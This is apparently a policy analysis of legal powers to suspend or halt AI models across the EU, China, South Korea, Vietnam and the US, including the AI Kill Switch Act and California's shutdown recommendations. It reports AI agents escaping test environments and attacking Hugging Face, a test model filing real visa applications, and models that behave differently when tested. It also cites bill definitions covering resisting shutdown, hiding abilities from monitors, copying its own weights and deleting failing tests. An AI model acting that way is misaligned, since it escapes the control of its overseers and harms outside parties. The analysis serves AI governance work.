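Article 93 of the EU's AI Act probably does not cover a model that only its developer can use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. European Commission guidance defines placing a model on the market as first making it available. A company that already sells one model in Europe has to answer the Commission's questions, but Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict "the model", which most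 naturally means one already on the market. The Commission might argue that an unreleased successor is just a new version of a model it has restricted, but that reading is untested.

Before release, the decision to halt a model lies mainly with its developer. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit not to market a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but Perez points out that each company decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable. According to Soares, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the code, and Meta has not.

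The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began. It asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, links the requests to incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. It adds that the Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, so that it does not have to rely only on developers' reports.

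As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under Article 93. It has political reasons to be careful, since most leading developers are American. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, Soares reports. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intends to keep a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

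### National authorities and risky AI systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working product such as a hiring tool or a medical chatbot. National market surveillance authorities supervise many of these products. Their main power is in Article 79, which covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*.

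The authority first evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority also informs the Commission and other member states when the problem extends beyond its borders. If the EU review finds the national measure justified, every member state must restrict the system.

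This procedure could leave a dangerous system on sale for three weeks, so it suits a faulty product better than an emergency. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority can require the company to remove the danger "without undue delay", within a period the authority sets.

Authorities can already use Article 79, but many of the duties a company might breach have not yet taken effect. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until those rules apply, an authority that finds a risky hiring tool may struggle to identify a rule that the company has broken.

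The same package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, also removed many products from the supervision of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT falls into the first group because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. National authorities still supervise a start-up's product that runs on OpenAI's model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists some exceptions that national authorities also supervise, including systems used by courts, police and border control.

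Article 79 allows an authority to prohibit a system from "being made available on its national market". A French authority could keep out a system that was on sale in Germany but not yet in France. But it would need a particular system to evaluate, so it couldn't use the article against products that companies were only planning.

### Halts under data-protection and platform law

European regulators have already stopped AI and online services without using the AI Act. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

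The Garante used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a national authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing personal data. In April it listed conditions for lifting the order, including clearer information for users, a way for them to object to the use of their data, and age checks. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline.

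The block resembles the US order against Anthropic. In both cases an official restricted less than the whole product, and the company withdrew all of it from the people affected. But the Garante explained its reasons publicly and gave OpenAI a list of requirements to work through. The Garante could act because ChatGPT handled personal data, so it would have had no similar ground for blocking a model that was skilled at hacking but handled personal data lawfully.

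Data-protection law, however, may apply earlier in development than the AI Act. Training a model on personal data counts as processing that data, so an authority could in principle order a developer to stop training before it released anything. This would help only if the training data was the problem.

The TikTok Lite case came closer to a suspension of something new. In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission worried that the programme would be addictive, especially for children. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, TikTok should have assessed such risks before launch. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme across the EU while it investigated.

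TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later, so the Commission never had to issue the order. TikTok also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and in August the Commission made that promise binding. The Commission relied mainly on the missing risk assessment and did not have to prove that the programme had harmed anyone, which would have been much harder within days of a launch.

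The Digital Services Act expressly allows interim measures in urgent cases, unlike Article 93 of the AI Act. It could be useful against an AI feature on a large social network. In January 2026, for example, Help Net Security reported that the Commission had opened an investigation into X under this law after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. But the law governs online intermediaries, so it gives the Commission little power over a developer that offers a model directly to businesses.

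### China

Chinese regulators may order a company to suspend its generative AI service if it refuses to correct a breach or if the circumstances are serious. This power comes from Article 21 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued the measures with six other departments.

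Perez describes suspension as the last step, after regulators have warned the company, criticised it in an official notice, or ordered it to correct the problem by a deadline. The phrase "or if the circumstances are serious" seems to allow regulators to skip those earlier measures. Several regulators share this power, each acting under its own statutes.

An order under Article 21 stops a service but does not prevent the developer from training or testing the model behind it. For new services, Article 17 provides for a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and regulators could presumably delay a launch by not accepting the filing. That works more like pre-release approval than suspension. For services offered from abroad, the internet regulator can ask other state bodies to take technical measures, such as blocking.

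A newer set of Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI services that imitate human companionship. Regulators may suspend new user registration for such a service, and may order a company to stop providing it if the company refuses to make corrections. Suspending registration is the closest thing in China's rules to an emergency suspension, because it blocks new users without cutting off existing ones, but it applies only to this kind of service.

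Perez concludes that the Chinese rules are designed mainly to control information. The 2023 measures support this, because they require a company that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. Rules about illegal content are a poor fit for a cyberattack by AI agents, where the problem would be what the system did on other people's computers.

### South Korea and Vietnam

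South Korea has the most explicit provision for an emergency. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from 2020, lets the head of any central government agency ask a company that develops or uses "intelligent information technology" to activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company has to comply unless it has good cause not to.

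The article covers developers as well as service providers, and the operation of the technology as well as services offered to outsiders. As worded, it would therefore let an agency shut down a model that its developer uses only internally, which the EU and Chinese powers probably do not allow. But the article requires bodily harm, so an event like the Hugging Face breach, with no reported injuries, might not qualify.

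Korea has also done little to make the power usable. The science minister may recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, but no rule requires them to, so an agency could order a company to use a function the company never built. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and none has an organisation dedicated to using it.

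South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks and to have humans oversee "high-impact" AI. Under Article 40, the science minister may investigate a suspected breach and order the company to end it. The minister could therefore stop a company from offering a high-impact system until it had the required safeguards. But such an order requires an investigation and a breach of the law, so the minister cannot use it to respond quickly to a danger the law doesn't cover.

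Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, comes closest to the basic form of an emergency suspension. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall the system and to notify the government. State agencies can also order a temporary suspension "when necessary", whether or not the company has failed in these duties. During a transition period, Article 35 lets the state authority suspend older systems that it judges likely to cause serious harm, even if there has been no incident. Both articles apply to particular systems and do not address other developers' upcoming releases.

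Many other countries have no comparable power. According to Perez, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Mexico and New Zealand had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Japan has an AI law, but it doesn't give officials the power to halt anything. Officials in these countries would have to use other laws, as Italy did in 2023.

### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic. It created only a voluntary arrangement, though the White House had considered something stronger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process in which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe".

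*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The test measures only hacking abilities, so a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might not be covered.

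The order doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a danger during the 30 days. They can try to persuade the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to require a delay. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an official merely for ignoring the disclaimer.

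California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but neither state's law gives an official the power to stop a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and says the idea has lost support.

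Federal officials therefore have to rely on general laws. Export controls have proved the fastest, though it is disputed whether they legally fit this use. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has required companies to destroy AI models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete models trained on users' faces without proper consent. In 2024 it obtained a court order that required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial-recognition models and barred it from using the technology in its shops for five years. The agency could plausibly bring a similar case against a developer that misled customers about safety. However, those orders followed investigations of past misconduct, and they depend on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted the models.

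Regulators of particular industries can act faster when AI is part of something they already license. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The permits covered both existing service and further testing, so the department could stop both. Chatbots and coding models don't need a permit, so officials have none to suspend.

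Other US laws contain the kind of time limit that an AI suspension would need, but they cannot be used to halt AI releases. The Clean Air Act, for instance, lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order against pollution for up to 60 days when going to court first is impractical. Workplace safety law gives the government less power, since an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site and the government has to ask a judge for an order.

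### Perez's survey of forty instruments

To find out how common such powers are, Perez collected forty laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that ban a particular output, such as sexual deepfakes. He checked whether each one lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private company to carry one out, or requires a system to have a built-in means of stopping. He also recorded what the halt would apply to.

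Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. The California act has little to do with emergencies. It requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that mark AI-generated content.

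Seven out of forty slightly understates how common binding powers are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address the same problem. The forty also include technical standards and company policies, which could hardly contain a binding public power. If the chatbot laws count as one entry, the list has 16 national and regional entries, including all seven binding ones. Perez also warns that the survey does not cover every country.

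Only three of the seven provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. In the EU, the law gives the "stop" button to the people who operate a high-risk system, and no public authority may press it. Article 93 of the AI Act is the only binding provision that applies to a general-purpose model. None of the seven targets a developer's decision to deploy a new model. In Perez's list, only voluntary commitments do that, including the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

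Perez also looked at what would happen after an order. An AI agent may depend on a model at one company, a program at another and servers at a third, so stopping one of them may leave the agent's work running elsewhere. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, or requires the companies involved to coordinate a stop. Most let the regulated company judge whether the danger is serious enough, or let the authority act only after a breach. Only the Chinese rules on AI companions require a company to keep records when it stops a service over a major security threat, and no instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service.

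More legal powers would solve only part of the problem. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 publicly reported AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional for harms such as false information or financial loss, and mostly technical for physical harm and for AI agents. A government that gains the power to halt an agent may still have no reliable technical way to do it.

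### Whether a regulator can freeze a whole class of releases

None of the laws described here expressly allows a regulator to suspend all new releases of a certain kind while it investigates a danger. The closest powers apply to one company, model or service at a time.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop | Can it reach an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Probably not |
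| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities | A risky AI system | Only if it is on sale elsewhere in the EU |
| China's 2023 measures, Article 21 | Several regulators | A generative AI service | No, though regulators may delay a filing |
| Korea's informatization act, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | A running system or the service it provides | Yes, if it is running and threatens life or health |
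| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | State agencies | A system involved in a serious incident | Unclear |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access to a model | Yes, but only for foreign users |

A regulator could try to get the same result with many separate orders. The European Commission, for example, could send an Article 93 request to every leading developer on the same day. But it would have to explain why the measure was necessary for each model, including those with no known fault. Developers could also still launch models not yet on the market.

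The US government may have the best chance of halting a whole class of AI models. The Commerce Department can control a category of technology as well as a single company's product, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies. A rule covering all models above some level of ability would formally stop only exports and access by foreigners, but the June order showed that this can be enough to make a model unavailable to Americans too. The rule would depend on the same disputed idea that using a model over the internet is an export.

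Legislators can ban a whole class of AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This is a permanent rule about a known harm, and the EU had to amend the AI Act to create it. Amending a law would take too long for an authority that needed to stop a newly discovered danger within days.

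## Bills and proposals that would create a suspension power

Amending a law after a new danger appears takes months, so several politicians want to give officials an emergency power in advance. The two most developed plans are the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, and a set of recommendations to California's legislature. Both mainly cover shutting down a dangerous model, with much less on holding back new releases. The federal bill would let officials hold back releases only under a generous reading of its text.

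### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's agency for protecting computer networks.

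The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, measured at current US cloud prices. The bill imposes duties on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts academic and non-commercial projects.

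These initial thresholds would leave out a new company that had spent heavily on training but had not yet sold much. They might also leave out a developer that only publishes its weights for others to download, since that is not clearly a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. But CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and it could consider how developers make their weights available. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* describes the agency as deciding which companies and models the law would cover.

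The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Loss of control also counts, and the bill sets no minimum harm for it. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission. Read literally, the definition also covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The main protection against a drastic order in such a case is the requirement that any action be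 "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

These events do not count if they happen during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that risked a shutdown order each time it found some would have an incentive to test less.

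But the exclusion might also cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal evaluation. CISA could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

The June order against Anthropic would be even harder to justify under this bill. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused measurable damage, and Amazon's researchers had found its weakness by testing it.

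Congressman Ted Lieu's office nevertheless claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that his bill deals with the problems behind both incidents, and complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits that attack so poorly. One added sentence would fix much of the problem by making clear that a test no longer counts as a test when the system reaches outsiders' computers.

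### From throttling to shutdown

CISA would have to require every covered company to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. An emergency order could include any of these actions.

The bill also lists milder measures: slowing the model down, limiting the computing power it can use, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. If a model were dangerously good at hacking, for example, a developer that could disable that ability alone might keep the rest of the service running. But CISA only has to consider requiring companies to prepare these measures. The Secretary could probably still order them, because the list of permitted actions is not exhaustive, but a company that had not already built a way to disable a single ability would struggle to do so within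 hours.

Under the bill, developers might have to be ready to use the milder measures when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary may issue an order only after an incident has occurred. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt if a model had already resisted a shutdown or deceived its monitors, but not on a forecast alone. Some supporters have blurred this distinction. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Lieu's announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

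After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, through an audit or inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress on the reasons for the order. Preserving the evidence would partly fill a gap that Perez found in existing laws. Investigators need the model as it was at the time of the incident, and a company rushing to repair it might change or delete important evidence.

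A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no condition for lifting it.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions, in either case after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher maximum, a company that just met the revenue threshold would owe a year of its covered revenue in 25 days. The largest developers could afford the fines for much longer, though the Attorney General could also take them to court.

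One exception could badly weaken these penalties. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty report or a broken monitoring tool. But if a technical defect made a shutdown mechanism fail during an emergency, the company could apparently repair it within 30 days and pay nothing. The exception should not apply to emergency orders.

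### Whether the Act could stop an unreleased model

The four actions listed in the bill all apply to a system that is running or has users, and none forbids a developer from releasing a model for the first time.

The bill could still affect an unreleased model, because it defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power, not by whether anyone outside the company can use it. Suppose a developer that earns billions from its released models is testing a more expensive successor internally. If the successor caused a covered incident, the Secretary could probably order the developer to shut it down, which would also delay its release.

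The bill's wording is ambiguous, however, about whether it covers unreleased and newly released models. A covered company must make "such technology" available to others and must have earned $500 million from it the year before. If "such technology" means the particular model that caused the incident, the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model, or one released this year, which earned nothing last year. A court would probably count revenue from all of the company's covered systems instead, because the narrower reading would exempt the newest and most capable models. But the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu describes the bill as dealing with incidents in which a "deployed AI model goes rogue", and a developer's lawyers would quote that to support the narrower reading.

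Even on the broader reading, the Secretary could not hold back a model merely because it had done badly in tests before release. The Secretary also could not stop other developers from releasing models with the same suspected fault, because an order can only go to "the covered entity at issue". After an incident with one model, the Secretary might be able to order the same company to stop running another model trained in a similar way, since the bill does not expressly limit an order to the system that caused the incident.

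The list also omits stopping a training run, though "shut down such technology" might cover it. If Congress wants the Act to authorize emergency suspensions of releases, it should add postponing a release to the list and specify when that is allowed.

### The case for and against the federal bill

The sponsors argue first that no US law requires the most powerful developers to be able to switch off their own systems. This is a strong argument for the bill's technical requirements. Without them, the government might order a shutdown that the company has no quick way to carry out. The same weakness makes South Korea's emergency power doubtful.

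A shutdown could cause serious harm if hospitals or banks relied on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring CISA to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do. But when the Secretary issues an order, the bill requires only that the order be proportionate to the incident and that the Secretary consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. It should also expressly require the Secretary to consider the effect on people who depend on the system.

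Another worry is that the power would slow American developers down. Moran responds that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that people must keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers with reliable controls will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. He may be right about the controls, since a bank will probably be more willing to use an AI agent that it knows someone can stop. Although this supports building an off switch, it does not show that customers would be happier if the Department of Homeland Security could use it.

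The polling that Lieu's office cites has a similar limit. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters support requiring developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. By Lieu's description, the question was about the capability, and voters might feel differently about a government order that took away a tool they use at work.

### California's recommendations

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 and returned to the idea two years later. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he directed state agencies to study whether requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models would be technically feasible and effective. He was responding to cyberattacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and to growing public alarm, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

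The agencies answered in November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, presented it in Washington as "a template" for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

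Under the proposal, the developer has the first duty to contain a dangerous system. According to Al Bayan, the state would step in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not act. This protects companies that respond quickly, but it requires clarity about what counts as a refusal, which the White House and Anthropic disagreed about in June. A California law should require officials to put their demand in writing, with a deadline, unless the danger leaves no time to do so.

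UA.News reports that the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction against a state order, but the order would already be in force. In a case like Fable 5, officials would probably have had to consider first whether a stricter filter or limiting access to known customers would be enough, because of the rule that they must use the least restrictive measure. The federal bill has no equivalent of California's duty to rescind an order once the danger has passed.

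After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. The investigation should cover whether the order itself was justified, so that the state learns from its own mistakes as well as the developer's.

California's plan covers internal work more clearly than the federal bill, because developers would have to prepare to stop training runs as well as released products. They would also have to plan shutdowns with the cloud companies that supply their servers. Perez found no law in force that requires the companies behind an AI system to coordinate a shutdown. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist being switched off or copy parts of itself elsewhere.

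The proposal would also get information to officials sooner, which would make an emergency power more useful. Developers now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the federal bill would also allow 15. The California report recommends 48 hours, or 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but a 15-day limit would have let it wait until 4 August to inform the government.

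The report may also extend the law to more companies. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed a recommendation that companies that spend heavily on AI research should count as "large frontier developers", whatever their revenue. This rule would cover well-funded newcomers that the federal bill's revenue threshold leaves out.

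### The cap on AI that designs its successors

California's agencies also want the state to have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The fear is that each model might build a more capable one faster than people can check the results. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a power to cap the development and use of such systems.

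The governor's summary proposes an authority to set a cap, which officials might set high, low or not at all. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, reacted to the report in stronger terms, writing that California was "BANNING" recursive self-improvement.

Unlike an emergency suspension, the cap would restrict research inside a company, possibly for years, and officials would not need to wait for an incident. It is closer to a moratorium on one method of development. It could still affect releases, because a developer that relied on automated research would have fewer new models to offer.

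Drawing the line would be difficult because engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and a model could do most of the work on its successor while a person approved each step. According to CalMatters, the report would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That is a sensible start, since the state needs to know how common the practice is before it can choose a limit. But computing power is a rough measure, because it would show how much automated research a company was doing but not whether a human still understood it.

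### Objections to the California plan

California's biggest difficulty may be the federal government. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state, so one state order could remove a model from users in every other state and abroad. Newsom says California has to act because Congress and the president have not. That reason would not protect a state law from Congress, and in September senators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws.

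The plan also relies heavily on the independent testers, whom the developers might be paying. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told state senators in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report suggests that the state could assign testers to companies and revoke the licences of testers that lose their independence. Bullock, who praised the report as a whole, notes that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the testers. Those decisions probably matter most to the testers' independence.

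Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria by which these organisations can apply for approval. If legislators pass a shutdown law early in the year, it could take effect before anyone is approved to check that the shutdown mechanisms work. Legislators could let state officials or federal testers do the first checks.

The plan deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health, so some people will think it too narrow. According to the report, a system of licensed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. The narrow scope is an advantage for an emergency shutdown power, because a court or an ordinary regulator can usually deal with even serious discrimination by an AI system without switching off a model within hours.

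Bullock had expected the shutdown proposal to be "kind of silly / not useful" and was pleasantly surprised. His opinion deserves some weight because he began as a sceptic, although the governor's office chose which reactions to publish. According to CalMatters, Anthropic publicly welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation. The company's own draft bill would require a judge to rule before a halt, so it may well resist a state power to order a halt before a judge rules.

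The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them from January to put "real shutdown authority" into law. AVERI wants faster action and has asked Newsom to call a special session or use powers he already has. For now, California has to use the courts. The week the report was released, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit may eventually punish a developer or change its behaviour, but it is a poor way to stop a model that is already attacking other companies' computers.

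### Proposals that deal with releases directly

The AI Regulator Act, a Senate bill from Bennet and Welch, comes closer to an emergency suspension in the strict sense. Its six-month limit is an advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders could continue indefinitely.

Anthropic's draft also covers releases. Its thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, are higher than the ten deaths or $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act, but they apply to harm that might happen, while the Act's apply only to harm that already has. The government could therefore use Anthropic's version to stop a dangerous model before its first release, if it could persuade a judge in time.

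California ballot initiative 25-0034A1 proposed a commission that could delay expansions of an AI system's capabilities, the type of change that matters most for safety. The commission could delay an update that made an existing model much better at hacking, but not a new version that only corrected spelling mistakes. It would need good tests to tell the difference, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

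*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests strengthening the first two of the four phases of Chinese emergency management, which are prevention, warning, response and recovery. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and decide in advance which safeguards each level of danger requires. Several Western developers already have policies of this kind. Such planning could make an existing power to halt releases less arbitrary, but it would not give officials a new one.

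### The two main plans compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that used over $100 million of computing power | Large frontier developers, possibly including some with little revenue |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | State officials |
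| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred outside testing | An imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, when the company can't or won't act |
| Possible orders | Stopping answers, ending or suspending access, shutdown | The least restrictive measure that works, up to a full shutdown |
| Unreleased models | Probably covered if the company already qualifies | Covered, including training runs |
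| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaking the emergency provisions | For the legislature to set |
| Review | After the order takes effect, by the Secretary and a federal appeals court | After the order takes effect; a judge may suspend it |
| End of the order | No time limit or lifting condition | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Status | House bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 | Recommendations published in November 2026, not law |

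## What evidence should trigger a suspension

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident, while California's plan would let them act on strong evidence that a catastrophe was close. Four kinds of event could justify a halt: harm that has occurred, a near miss, a demonstration of a dangerous capability or a safeguard failure, and a breach of a duty such as reporting. These events differ in how early they appear and how strong the evidence they provide is.

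### Four kinds of trigger

Harm that has already occurred is the easiest trigger to defend, because officials can point to injuries or damage rather than rely on a forecast. It also covers faults that nobody thought to test for. But a suspension then comes too late for the first victims, so this trigger is a poor defence against dangers whose first accident could be catastrophic.

Which harms the law counts also matters. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), California legislators responded to the bill's opponents partly by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may therefore fall outside both states' reporting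 rules.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real form online. The department processed none of the applications, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A regulator that acted only after harm occurred would have ignored the episode, although the same behaviour could have been serious on a site that moved money or ordered medicines.

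If every near miss triggered a suspension, OpenAI could hardly release anything. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California, in a lawsuit filed in November, said the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A near miss is a better reason for a suspension when it recurs after a fix, or when the next model is trained with the same methods.

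If tests show that a model has a dangerous capability or that its safeguards fail, an authority can act before the model causes harm outside the laboratory. Developers already respond to this kind of evidence. In 2025 several strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

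However, a dangerous model may pass its tests, because some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the international report's warning about an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. An alarming result may also mean little if rival models can do the same thing, as Anthropic argued in defence of Fable 5.

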